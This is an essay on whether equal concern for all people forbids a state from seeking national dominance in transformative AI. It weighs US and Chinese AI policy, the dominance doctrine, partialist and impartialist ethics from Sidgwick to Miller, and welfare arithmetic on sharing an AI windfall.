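# Does equal concern for everyone rule out seeking national advantage in transformative AI?

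## The question and what is at stake

One question in the ethics of international relations is whether a state may seek an advantage in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for its own citizens' sake. The question arises wherever officials can speed up a national AI programme, for instance by paying for data centres or keeping advanced chips from rivals. Success could make their citizens richer and safer, but it could also leave everyone else dependent on a technology whose use they have no vote on. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%, so an American success could leave about 96% of humanity dependent in this way, and a Chinese success about 83%.

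If foreigners' interests count as much as citizens' interests, officials seem to owe foreigners as well as citizens a justification for seeking national advantage in transformative AI. Some argue that no such justification exists. Others reply that a world led by the right state would be better for everybody, including foreigners, in which case equal concern might even favour seeking that advantage.

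### Terms

*Impartiality* here means giving equal interests the same weight, no matter whose they are or where that person lives. An impartial person can still treat people differently, as a doctor does when she sees the sicker of two patients first. *National priority* is a state's policy of giving its own citizens' interests more weight than foreigners' when it pursues AI advantage. A government practises national priority if it would accept a large loss to foreigners for a small gain to its citizens, but not if it funds research at home because that is where it can do the most good for everyone.

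*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition doesn't specify whether the change takes five years or fifty, or whether any one country ends up more powerful than the rest.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state could have this capability and decline to use it. *One-power control*, also called a unipolar world, is an outcome in which a single state decides how transformative AI is used worldwide. Under *shared control*, several states or a joint body hold that power, and no state can override the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known term "singleton" covers any world order with one highest decision-making agency that can fend off every threat to its supremacy. A world federation in which no member could overrule the others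 would be both a singleton and a case of shared control.

### From a lead to dominance

In most industries, a lead is profitable for a while and then erodes. Some analysts expect AI to be different, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls their view the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems will at some point do most or all of the work of improving AI. Progress will then depend on how good the existing systems are at research, so the state with the better systems will improve them faster and a small lead will grow. The leader will use its systems for military work, including missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, swarms of autonomous drones, and automated factories. Its military superiority will let it shut down every other AI programme, by force or by threat, and no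 new rival will be able to arise.

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. The AI estimate combines a factor of 10 from more efficient models with a factor of 2.5 from more computing hardware. If AI research effort kept growing that fast after matching human effort, a century's worth of technological progress would fit into less than ten years. A state one year behind would then be missing progress that used to take a decade or more.

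Scott Alexander made the sceptical case in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5 was released. He observed that electricity, cars and computers made some of their pioneers rich but left the balance of power roughly unchanged, because every developed country ended up with them. Nuclear weapons were an exception, since a country either had the bomb or did not. AI seemed to him more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind has slightly worse systems and can catch up by stealing the technology. He accepted that a machine improving itself at enormous speed could make the race real, but doubted that this would happen while computing power was the scarce input. His history is more reassuring for developed countries than for others, and an impartial observer would also want to know how long poorer countries waited for electricity.

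The US government is worried about theft. President Donald Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from adversaries. Rivals can also take countermeasures before a lead has fully developed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of the dominance view whom Amadori and colleagues quote, worries about last-ditch military attempts to sabotage the leading programme. Weapons also take time to build and test. The Forethought researchers themselves expect slower progress wherever it depends on expensive or slow experiments, and a leader whose missile defence has never been tested in a real attack has poor grounds for ignoring an enemy's warheads.

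By December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, does a growing share of their research and has solved famous open problems in mathematics. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The strongest public models are American, and the best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. These developments make the early steps of the dominance argument more credible than they were when Alexander wrote. They provide much less evidence about the last steps, because a lead of months over a rival that is also improving is not yet a decisive strategic advantage.

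### What the two governments say they want

The United States has had an explicit policy of seeking AI dominance since January 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). In July 2025 he went further and called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'*. That December, he tied AI leadership to "dominance across many domains" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

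Officials name Americans as the beneficiaries of winning the AI race. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the Trump administration promises that winning will bring flourishing, competitiveness and security "for the American people". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) names the same beneficiaries and adds a military aim, "technological overmatch against every adversary". Foreigners appear mostly as adversaries, allies or customers. With the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump set up a national effort to sell complete American AI systems abroad, so that other countries would adopt American technologies, standards and governance models. Such exports would spread the benefits of AI to other countries while making them dependent on American suppliers.

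The government's AI website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, now describes a race for global dominance in "super intelligence". The wording follows Trump's order in September 2026 that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The new wording is therefore weak evidence of a new plan to build machines that surpass people at everything, which is what "superintelligence" usually means.

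Trump has also defended the race himself, telling CNBC in July 2026, "I really think whoever's number one is going to really win the race" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). In September he played down the need to check AI development, expressed concern about losing the lead to China, and said that winning would help address the technology's risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The remark about risks is the most interesting for an impartialist, because it points to a benefit that foreigners could share.

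In March 2026, China's legislature adopted the country's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the drafters want "a dominant position of technological development" and intend to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications" while exploring pathways towards general AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects the plan's "extraordinary measures" with a bid for global leadership in AI. EUCLERA translates the phrase as "unconventional measures", which cover a list of inputs and industries that includes chips and basic software. Janes, the defence publisher, describes the plan's military side as a move towards "intelligentised" warfare with AI and autonomous systems. The plan's overarching goal is the rejuvenation of the Chinese nation.

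There is also a good deal of universal language. The same plan includes promises to promote a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, help countries of the Global South build AI capacity, and work for a global AI ecosystem with "shared benefits". The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity", and a July 2026 notice on the government site gov.cn describes an international plan for AI ethics in similar terms.

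Beijing and Washington sound different partly because they are addressing different audiences. Trump's orders go to American agencies and are written with American voters in mind, while the Chinese action plan is for foreign governments. Chinese planners write of securing "strategic initiative in fierce international competition" in the document that guides their own officials. We can't tell from such statements how much weight either government would give to foreigners once it had the power to ignore them.

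### The impartialist argument

The case against national priority runs as follows:

1. Equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever and wherever the people who have them are.
2. This requirement applies to states and their officials as well as to private persons.
3. In the pursuit of transformative AI, national priority yields less expected welfare for all people together than some alternative open to the state.
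4. Therefore a state that practises national priority in this pursuit acts wrongly.

A policy's expected welfare is the average of the total welfare of everyone across its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that a state acts wrongly when it passes over a policy with higher expected welfare. Utilitarians accept this. Other people give everyone equal weight but think that an agent is sometimes allowed to do less than the best, or that the distribution of welfare matters as well as the total. Many also reject premise 2 and hold that officials owe something special to the compatriots who appointed them. But facts about AI bear most directly on the premise about expected welfare.

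An example with invented numbers shows what that claim requires. Take a world of 100 people, 4 of them citizens of the leading state. A national AI programme would give each citizen 10 units of welfare and each foreigner 1 unit. A joint programme with other states would give everyone 2 units. The national programme adds 40 + 96 = 136 units and the joint programme 200, so an impartial official chooses the joint one. Suppose instead that the official counts a foreigner's unit as only a fraction *w* of a citizen's. The national programme then scores 40 + 96*w* and the joint programme 8 + 192*w*, so the official chooses the national programme when *w* is below one third. An official who gives citizens only mild priority would therefore still choose the joint programme.

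Small changes to the numbers reverse the result. If the national programme is worth 2 units to each foreigner, perhaps through cheap medicines and software, it totals 232 units and beats the joint programme's 200 even with everyone counted equally. A larger population can have the same effect. With the original gains per person, a state with 17 of the 100 people would produce 170 + 83 = 253 units by going it alone. The larger a state's share of humanity, the less its concern for its own people can differ from concern for everyone, provided that the gain per citizen does not shrink as the number of citizens grows.

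The argument also depends on the word "open" in premise 3. A joint programme is not open to a state whose rivals would refuse to join or would cheat after joining. If the only other realistic outcome is a rival's victory, the impartial official must compare two national programmes, and neither choice can secure the 200 units.

### Three things a state might seek

"Advantage" covers several aims, and the argument has a different force against each.

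A state may want a larger share of the profits, tax revenue and well-paid jobs that AI brings, while foreigners can still use the technology and build their own. The objection from equal concern is then mainly about distribution. It depends on whether the same wealth would do more good elsewhere, and later governments can correct a bad division through trade, aid or taxes. The prospect of national profit may also attract investment that increases the total gains.

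A country may instead want a temporary lead, to be used for some purpose and then given up or allowed to fade. Aschenbrenner's proposal, as Amadori and colleagues quote it, is partly of this type. Once an American victory is clear, the United States would offer its rivals non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting limits on the spread of the technology. Advocates of a democratic entente, a coalition of democracies with a clear lead in advanced AI, have related hopes. An impartialist can support such a lead if it allows time for safety work or brings about an agreement that no one could otherwise get. But the impartialist also has to weigh the haste that the attempt provokes in rivals and the chance that the country in the lead never makes the offer.

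Permanent control is control by one power with no expected end, and it has the largest stakes, for both good and harm. If the ruling state neglects foreigners, they and their descendants have no rival power to turn to and no later chance to bargain. The benefits would last just as long if the state gave foreigners' interests full weight. Whether national priority lowers expected welfare in this case therefore depends on the ruling state's values and on how well shared control would work instead.

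A person can consistently condemn a bid for permanent control but accept a bid for a temporary lead, or accept both and object to how a state divides the profits. The official texts are unclear about which aim a government has. They give no end date for "sustain and enhance", but "dominance" may mean little more than the largest market share.

Those who begin the race do not fully control whether it leads to a temporary lead or permanent control. Officials who want only a temporary lead may hand their successors the means of permanent control if the dominance doctrine is right, while those who want permanent control will gain only a few years of advantage if the sceptics are right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after highly capable AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Other countries therefore have reason to ask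 a state that says it wants only a temporary lead for its terms for sharing power now, while it still needs their chips, markets or consent.

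## Whether equal weight permits a state to favour its citizens

Premise 2 of the impartialist argument extends impartiality from private individuals to states and their officials. Ordinary political practice seems to conflict with it. Voters expect their government to spend most of their taxes at home, although some of the money would do more good abroad, and few think this is wrong. An impartialist must either condemn the practice or explain how equal concern for everyone can lead to it.

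### The case for impartiality

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for moral principles that were self-evident but not empty. One principle he accepted is that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it can't be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different people. There must be some relevant difference in their natures or circumstances. Another is that, from what he called the point of view of the universe, any one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. He added that a rational being ought to aim at good in general and not only at some part of it.

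Consistency alone requires little of a state. Goodin (1988) noted in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* that a rule that all parents should look after their own children is universal, since it applies to every parent alike. An American official could follow a similar rule and put Americans first, as long as she accepts that Chinese officials may put the Chinese first. The principle about value is more demanding, because it lets us judge the rule by what happens when everyone follows it. If two governments each seek a decisive strategic advantage for their own citizens, they are following the same rule, and they may end up in a hurried race that is bad for both populations.

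Partialists think that we may or must care more about some people than about others. They can accept that nobody matters more from the point of view of the universe, but they deny that a mother or a government minister has to act from that point of view. Sidgwick answered that we have a duty to aim at good in general, but he took that duty to be self-evident, and a partialist who disagrees has little reason to accept it.

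Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) relies on a more concrete principle. Singer wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. He assumed that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. On Singer's view, the duty is the same however far away the child is, and however many other people could help but don't. He concluded that people in rich countries ought to give away far more than they do, and that refusing is wrong, not just ungenerous.

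He held governments to the same standard. Britain had given £14.75 million for the refugees, while its share of the Concorde airliner's unrecoverable development costs was projected to reach £440 million. Like a national AI programme, Concorde was a national technology project, though nobody expected it to give Britain and France power over other countries.

Singer accepted one reason for helping nearby people first, which is that we may know better what they need and be better able to provide it. He thought modern communications and transport had largely removed this reason. Three decades later, in *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) wrote that he knew of nobody who had disputed his claim about distance as such. But distance is different from citizenship, since an expatriate living far away is still a citizen. Singer's definition of a comparable sacrifice also includes "doing something that is wrong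 in itself", so anyone who thinks it wrong in itself for a government to neglect its citizens can accept his principle and still put citizens first.

### Hare's two levels

An impartialist can also endorse some favouritism. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, we consider a case in full detail and look for a judgement we could accept in each person's position. Hare argued that this leads us to whatever is best on balance for everyone involved. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, that our upbringing has made second nature, and we feel bad when we break them.

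Only a being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, which Hare called the archangel, could think critically all the time. The rest of us lack time and information, and we "cook" our reasoning to suit ourselves. A person in trouble easily concludes that a lie would help him a great deal and do little harm to anyone else. Simple principles protect us from such reasoning, and we should use critical thinking to choose them, based on the cases that actually occur. If seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, a sensible driver always wears one, even after hearing stories about burning cars.

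"Look after your own citizens" could be a principle of this kind, and Goodin cites Hare's later book *Moral Thinking* as favourable to the idea. An official who had to work out the effects on all humanity before approving a road would approve few roads and probably misjudge the effects. An archangel who counted everyone equally might therefore want road officials to think mainly of the people who will use the road.

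Officials have very little experience of bids for decisive strategic advantage, and a principle that works well for road-building may work badly here. On Hare's theory, a new kind of situation calls for critical thinking. But this is also where officials are most likely to reason in their own favour, because it suits them to conclude that their country's dominance would be best for humanity. Hare thought that philosophers could give no general rule for when to think critically, since it depends on how far each of us can trust his own powers and character. Officials who take his warning seriously have reason to keep to their other principles when considering such a bid, including those against breaking agreements and attacking people who have not attacked them, because such principles are most useful when somebody has a clever argument for ignoring them.

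### Goodin's assigned responsibilities

Robert Goodin explained how favouritism towards compatriots could follow from equal concern. He first observed that governments must in some respects treat foreigners better than citizens. A government may tax its citizens' earnings abroad, conscript them, dam a river to the disadvantage of those downstream, and let a factory's fumes damage their property, but international law forbids it to do any of these things to foreigners living in their own countries. US law capped nuclear operators' liability at $560 million, but if a partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor in Detroit had polluted Canada, the cap would not have limited the damages due to Canadians. Goodin used long-standing law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion, so his examples are better evidence of what states have accepted than of what is right. If the same pattern holds for AI, a government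 may expose its own citizens to the risks of an untested system for benefits they will share, but it may not do the same to foreigners.

Goodin rejected one explanation of the pattern, that a nation is like a club whose members bear burdens for one another's benefit and owe outsiders only non-interference. Such a club would expel people with severe lifelong disabilities if they would never contribute as much as they received, and it would admit every foreign worker who contributed more than they received. States keep their disabled citizens, as most of us think they should, and often deny foreign workers full membership.

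Goodin's alternative begins with the duties that everyone owes to everyone, both to help and not to harm. We carry out some of these duties better when particular people take responsibility for particular cases. If hundreds of bathers swim out to one drowning man, they get in each other's way and several people may drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospital patients do better with a doctor of their own than with a tiny fraction of every doctor's time. Goodin argued that states divide up the protection of humanity in the same way. An official's special duty to her citizens is her share of the general duty, and national boundaries determine whom it covers.

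The official may press her own citizens' claims because other people have officials to press theirs. This permission weakens when some people have no such official. Stateless refugees, and people whose government can't or won't protect them, become the responsibility of all states together, just as a patient assigned to no doctor becomes the responsibility of all the hospital's doctors. No single state has to take in every refugee, but it is wrong for any state to press its citizens' claims strongly to the disadvantage of people who have no one to speak for them. If some states have too few resources for the people in their care, others should help them or change the assignment. Goodin thought the existing assignment was so poor that giving priority to compatriots was often, perhaps ordinarily, wrong.

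An invented example shows how equal weight can permit a state to favour its citizens. Two countries of equal size each have a government with 10 units of effort to spend. The first 5 units spent on a population meet its urgent needs, and each produces 6 units of welfare if the people's own government spends it but 4 if a foreign government does, because foreigners know less about local needs. Each further unit produces 3 if spent by their own government and 2 if spent by a foreign one. If each government spends all its effort on its own people, each country gets 30 + 15 = 45 units of welfare and the world gets 90. A government that moved one unit of effort abroad would lose 3 units of welfare at home and produce only 2 there, so favouritism is best for the two populations together.

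Now suppose the second government loses all power to protect its people. If the first government still attends only to its own citizens, the world gets 45 units. If it spends half its effort abroad, the world gets 30 + 20 = 50. Equal concern now requires it to help, though the total is still 40 units lower than before.

### When a lead disarms other protectors

An AI lead need not deprive anyone of a protector. If American firms merely earn more than French ones, the French government can still tax, police and bargain on its people's behalf, and Goodin's condition holds about as well as before. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could disable French defences or shut down French computers, and the French government could then protect its citizens only as far as the leading state allowed. The leading state's officials were permitted to favour their own citizens on the condition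 that people elsewhere had protectors too. By gaining such an advantage, they would have destroyed that condition and could no longer claim that people elsewhere were someone else's responsibility.

In a footnote, Goodin described a duty that would apply before the boats are gone. States that want to attend only to their own citizens must make sure that everyone has a competent protector, just as bathers who want to swim undisturbed must appoint a lifeguard. On this view, a state that seeks a large AI lead would owe other countries some means of protecting themselves that doesn't depend on its goodwill, such as a real share in controlling the most powerful systems.

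The leading state might offer to protect everybody itself. If AI made it far better than other governments at preventing disease and war, assigning all of humanity to its care could seem efficient. Goodin answered a version of this objection in which a poor state volunteers to become a rich state's colony. He replied that his theory would favour this only if the colony's people had no very strong interest in national autonomy and the colonial power promoted their interests instead of exploiting them. He suggested that anyone who finds the proposal absurd probably doubts that one of those conditions would hold.

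Goodin's theory therefore doesn't exclude control by one power in principle. It might allow a state to favour its citizens, or even to govern the world, but not both, because a state that took on the protection of everyone would have to give everyone's interests equal weight.

### Relationships and nationality

Partialists think Goodin has the explanation backwards. William Godwin, an eighteenth-century forerunner of the utilitarians, imagined a fire from which you can save either a great public benefactor or your mother, and he chose the benefactor. Most people recoil from this, and they would not think much better of a son who rescued his mother because society runs more smoothly when sons look after their mothers. Partialists think he should save her because she is his mother.

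Samuel Scheffler (1995), in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, examined "associative duties", the duties people have as relatives, friends, colleagues or compatriots. One argument for them is that close relationships are among the greatest goods in life and nobody can have them without a commitment to sometimes put the other person's interests first, so morality must permit these commitments, which in turn create duties. Scheffler pointed out that this argument shows at most that I may favour my friend, not that I must. Many people nonetheless believe that they have duties to a family or nation simply because they were born into it, whether or not they ever agreed to them.

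Scheffler also set out an objection on behalf of outsiders. A, B and C start with equal duties to one another. A and B then join a rewarding group, and each now owes the other more. They will put each other's interests before C's, while C, who belongs to no group, owes them as much as ever. Membership already benefits A and B, and the new duties give them a second advantage at C's expense. The objection is stronger if A and B were richer to begin with. Scheffler remarked that many people find it most convincing when the group is a nation. The citizens of a leading AI state would fit the description closely, since they would probably be rich already and would also have first claim on the new wealth. But the objection applies to friends and families too, and few people would give up all favouritism towards their friends because of it.

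David Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, defended national ties in particular. On his view, a group generates special duties if it has value in itself, does not rest on injustice, and could not function as the kind of group it is without those duties. A criminal gang fails this test, but Miller thinks nations pass it, because people value their national identity for its own sake and it gives them the solidarity they need for democratic deliberation and social justice.

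Miller limits this partiality by requiring governments to respect everyone's human rights and deal fairly with other countries. He requires strict impartiality in the duty not to harm, so a government may not violate foreigners' basic rights even to secure large benefits for its citizens. In the duty to help, it may give its citizens' interests more weight. If foreigners' own government has failed them, Miller thinks other states have only a weak duty to step in, which generally comes after social justice at home. Goodin's theory makes that duty much stronger, because the failure removes the reason for putting citizens first.

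Miller's limits leave plenty of room for favouritism. Nils Holtug, in *The Cosmopolitan Strikes Back*, describes him as requiring equality among fellow nationals but only sufficiency abroad. On this view, if AI made every American a millionaire and left everyone else with just enough, the gap would not in itself be unjust. Holtug took up the traditional complaint that such differences depend on nationality, which is morally arbitrary. Miller replied, in a piece Saylor Academy carries as *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, that calling national membership arbitrary begs the question. He has a point, since we don't choose our parents either, yet few people think a son's special duties to them are a mistake. But a country of several hundred million strangers is not much like a family. The best-known arguments for partiality concern the attachments that give a person a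 sense of self, and Goodin thought these arguments apply only very weakly, if at all, to shared nationality.

### Officials as trustees

Another defence of national priority rests on the official's role rather than on a special bond between compatriots. Officials use money and powers that belong to other people. Citizens pay taxes, obey laws and sometimes go to war on their government's orders, and they expect officials to use these powers on their behalf. An official who diverts the budget to needier foreigners gives away what isn't hers, like a trustee who gives one orphan's inheritance to a poorer orphan. *The special obligations objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) lists guardianship alongside parenthood as a relationship that seems to create stricter duties than we owe to strangers. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo, whom Goodin quotes, held that a state deciding how to use "its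 own moneys" may put its citizens' welfare before that of aliens.

Even someone who thinks that private persons should be wholly impartial can accept the trustee argument. Citizens may have a duty to give away half their income and still have a right to a government that doesn't give it away for them. But a trustee has only the powers that the beneficiaries could hand over. If I may not seize my neighbour's house, my trustee may not seize it for me. Cardozo was writing only about how a state spends its own money. A trustee must also pay the beneficiaries' debts, so if citizens owe something to foreigners, their officials have to take account of it.

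An official who favours fellow citizens can also be compared to a lawyer, who may fight hard for a client and leave the other side's interests to the other side's lawyer. Goodin observed that this is acceptable only if everyone has a lawyer. By the same reasoning, an official would not be justified in leaving foreigners' interests to their own governments if the official's country had made those governments powerless.

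One-power control could also extend an official's duties as a trustee to foreigners. Officials answer to citizens partly because they have power over citizens, including the power to tax and imprison them. A state with one-power control would have power over foreigners too, and could decide which machines they may build and whether they may defend themselves. If living under officials' power gives people a claim on those officials, foreigners would have that claim, and an official could no longer say that she held office for citizens alone.

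### Declining to help and subordinating

These partialists mostly defend giving citizens extra help. In the earlier example of a world of 100 people, the national and joint AI programmes both benefited everyone, and an official who gave foreigners less than a third of a citizen's weight would choose the national one. Miller might accept this choice as reasonable partiality, because it leaves no foreigner worse off than before.

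Suppose instead that no joint programme is possible and that each of the 96 foreigners loses 1 unit because the national programme leaves them at the leading state's mercy. If everyone counts equally, the total is 40 − 96 = −56 units. An official who gave foreigners' losses a weight of 0.4 would still go ahead, because her total would be 40 − 38.4 = 1.6 units. On Miller's view, she may not apply the discount if the programme violates foreigners' basic rights.

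Scheffler noted that some people think the duty to help an associate can override the duty not to harm a stranger, even when the duty to help another stranger could not. A father might break into a pharmacy for his dying child but not for someone else's. Scheffler called this part of associative duty more controversial, and his example involves a benefit that the relative badly needs. The belief might support harsh measures to save citizens' lives, but it does not support taking away other countries' independence to make citizens richer.

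Some policies are hard to classify as withholding help or doing harm. A government that gives its citizens first use of a state-funded AI system is withholding help, and one that refuses to sell chips abroad seems to be doing the same. If it also threatens other countries to stop them selling their chips, it is interfering in trade between foreigners. Goodin noted that the classification can depend on the baseline, meaning how well off people would have been if we had not intervened. A country that was building an AI industry until someone cut off its chips has a stronger claim to have been harmed than a country that never expected to get chips.

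Many people would object to living at a dominant state's discretion even if it made them richer and never threatened anyone, as a servant might object to depending on a kind master. An impartialist can give equal weight to people's interest in independence as well as their interest in income, much as Goodin did in the case of the colony. Miller's argument also gives nationalists a reason to object. If nations are valuable partly because people can govern themselves through them, a nationalist who values his own country's self-government has to explain why other nations should lose theirs.

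Officials who believe that a rival is about to dominate them can reply that they are defending that self-government. The legal rules on Goodin's list also allow exceptions in an extreme emergency, when a state may requisition a foreign ship in its waters. A comparable emergency in AI might excuse measures that keep a rival from gaining control. But it would not justify keeping control after the danger had passed, just as it would not justify keeping the ship.

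## Who gains most from an extra dollar of AI wealth

In the examples so far, AI programmes gave people units of welfare directly. Real programmes produce money, medicines and machines, and the same sum benefits some people much more than others. An impartialist therefore has a reason to spread AI wealth widely even if nobody has a right to it.

### The value of a dollar at different incomes

*Diminishing marginal utility* means that the richer a person is, the less an extra dollar adds to their welfare. Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to *c*^(−η), where *c* is the amount a person can spend each year and η (eta) sets how quickly that value falls as *c* rises. At η = 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. At η = 1, it is worth half as much to someone who can spend twice as much, and at η = 2 a quarter as much.

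Someone living on $3 a day has $1,095 a year, and someone with $60,000 a year has about 55 times as much. An extra dollar is worth about 55 times as much to the poorer person at η = 1, and about 3,000 times as much (55 squared) at η = 2.

For larger sums, we add up the value of each successive dollar. At η = 1, a person's welfare is then the natural logarithm of income, ln *c*, so a 1% rise in income adds the same welfare whether the person is rich or poor. For other values of η, welfare is *c*^(1−η)/(1−η).

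Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 197 experts on how to value the distant future, and their median answer for η was 1 and their mean was 1.35. *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* supports a value of about 1.5, at which a dollar is worth about 400 times as much to the person on $3 a day. *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting* (Acland and Greenberg) gathered 1,711 estimates from 158 studies.

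Nobody can observe η directly. Researchers infer it from how much people pay to avoid risk, how they spread their spending over time, and how steeply governments tax high incomes. They usually treat these as measures of one number, but someone who insures everything he owns may not mind inequality at all, and tax rates depend on who has political influence as well as on how much money benefits people. Much of the evidence also comes from rich countries, and the value of money might not fall at the same rate across incomes from $1,095 to $60,000. These doubts affect the estimated size of the effect more than its direction. Even at η = 0.5, which is lower than most estimates, the dollar is worth seven times as much to the poorer person.

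### A $10 trillion windfall

This example uses a simplified world with invented round numbers. The richer group is 340 million people, about the population of the United States, with incomes of $60,000 a year each. The other 7.9 billion people have $12,000 each. Each person's welfare is the logarithm of their income. AI then produces an extra $10 trillion a year.

If the richer group keeps everything, each member gets $29,412 a year and gains ln(89,412/60,000) = 0.399 units of welfare. Across the group's 340 million members, that adds up to 136 million units. If everyone in the world gets an equal share, each person receives $1,214. Each member of the richer group then gains 0.020 units and everyone else gains 0.096 units each, for a total of 768 million units, about 5.7 times as much.

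Concentration might still be better if it made the windfall larger, perhaps because a national programme would move faster than a joint one. To match the equal split, each member of the richer group would have to gain 2.26 units, which would require an income of about $574,000. That would take a windfall of $175 trillion, about 17 times the original and more than the whole world's pre-AI income in the example.

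The result depends heavily on η:

| η | Value of a dollar at $3 a day, relative to $60,000 a year | Welfare from an equal split, relative to concentration | How much larger a concentrated windfall must be to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 times | 2.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 55 times | 5.7 times | 17 times |
| 2 | 3,000 times | 32 times | No size is enough |

At η = 2, money can add only a limited amount of welfare, and people who already have $60,000 are close to that limit. Giving the richer group infinite wealth would add less than a tenth as much welfare as splitting the $10 trillion equally. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to doubt that η is as high as 2 for very large gains.

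The example leaves out the differences within each group. Many of the 7.9 billion have far less than $12,000 and would gain more than the average suggests. But the example also assumes that every dollar reaches its recipient. Corruption and administration would take some of the money, though the equal split would still do more good if they took 80% of it.

### Extra weight for the worse off

So far, a unit of welfare has counted the same no matter who receives it. *Prioritarianism* is the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who gave the view its best-known statement, compared badly off people to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe. They would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, prioritarians think helping a badly off person is urgent because of how she is doing, whether or not anyone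 else is doing better.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed the view into a method for evaluating policies. In one version, the value of a small gain in welfare is proportional to *u*^(−γ), where *u* is the recipient's level of welfare and γ (gamma) is the strength of the priority. The value of an extra dollar is then *u*^(−γ) × *c*^(−η), so the priority multiplies the effect of diminishing marginal utility.

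To use this formula, we have to decide what counts as zero welfare, and we can't settle that by measurement. Suppose that welfare is logarithmic and reaches zero at $500 a year. The person on $60,000 then has about six times as much welfare as the person on $3 a day, and at γ = 1 a dollar for the poorer person counts about 335 times as much instead of 55. If welfare reaches zero at $250, that dollar counts about 200 times as much.

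Prioritarians also favour people whose troubles have little to do with money, such as prisoners and the chronically ill. They sometimes accept a lower total of wellbeing to help the worse off. For example, they might choose 10 units for someone badly off over 15 for someone well off, and a utilitarian will ask what justifies losing the other 5. In the windfall example the two views agree, because the equal split has both the larger total and the larger gain for the worse off.

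### Who has a claim to benefit

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that sharing is not optional, which this arithmetic alone does not establish. Their "Central Claim" is that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies. Permission to use the technology is not enough, so a farmer with no electricity does not benefit, in their sense, from an AI adviser that is free to all.

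In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Volvo, by contrast, developed the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use it without paying.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for the Central Claim. One is that people can't enjoy their human rights to health or education without modern technology, so they have a claim to the technology they need, but this claim ends once their basic needs are met. Another is that AI developers profit from what the paper calls the global tree of knowledge, which people all over the world have built up over centuries, so they owe something in return. It is less clear that developers owe it to everyone, including small children and the inhabitants of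 remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that since nobody can trace each person's contribution, broad sharing is the best practical way to meet this obligation. A further argument is that the rules of the world economy bind everyone and are unjust to many, so those who profit from them have a duty to help put things right. People who blame poverty mainly on bad national governments will find this less convincing.

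The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, is closest to the windfall example. It follows directly from act consequentialism, the theory that we must always do whatever has the best results. Many people reject that theory as too demanding or too permissive about sacrificing some people for others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore rely on a weaker principle, that we ought to do something extraordinarily good when we would give up little to do it. They think AI developers are often in this position.

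An obvious difficulty is that advanced AI is expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that we should judge a cost relative to the good it does, and that by this standard the cost of sharing is small. They acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute size of a sacrifice always matters. In the windfall example, if the richer group gave away a tenth of the windfall, each member would give up $2,941 a year and still be $26,471 better off than before AI, while total welfare would be about 50% higher than if the group kept everything. That fits the weaker principle fairly well. An equal split would cost each member more than $28,000 a year compared with keeping everything, which few people would call minor. So the weaker principle supports a substantial gift, but equal shares require a stronger principle.

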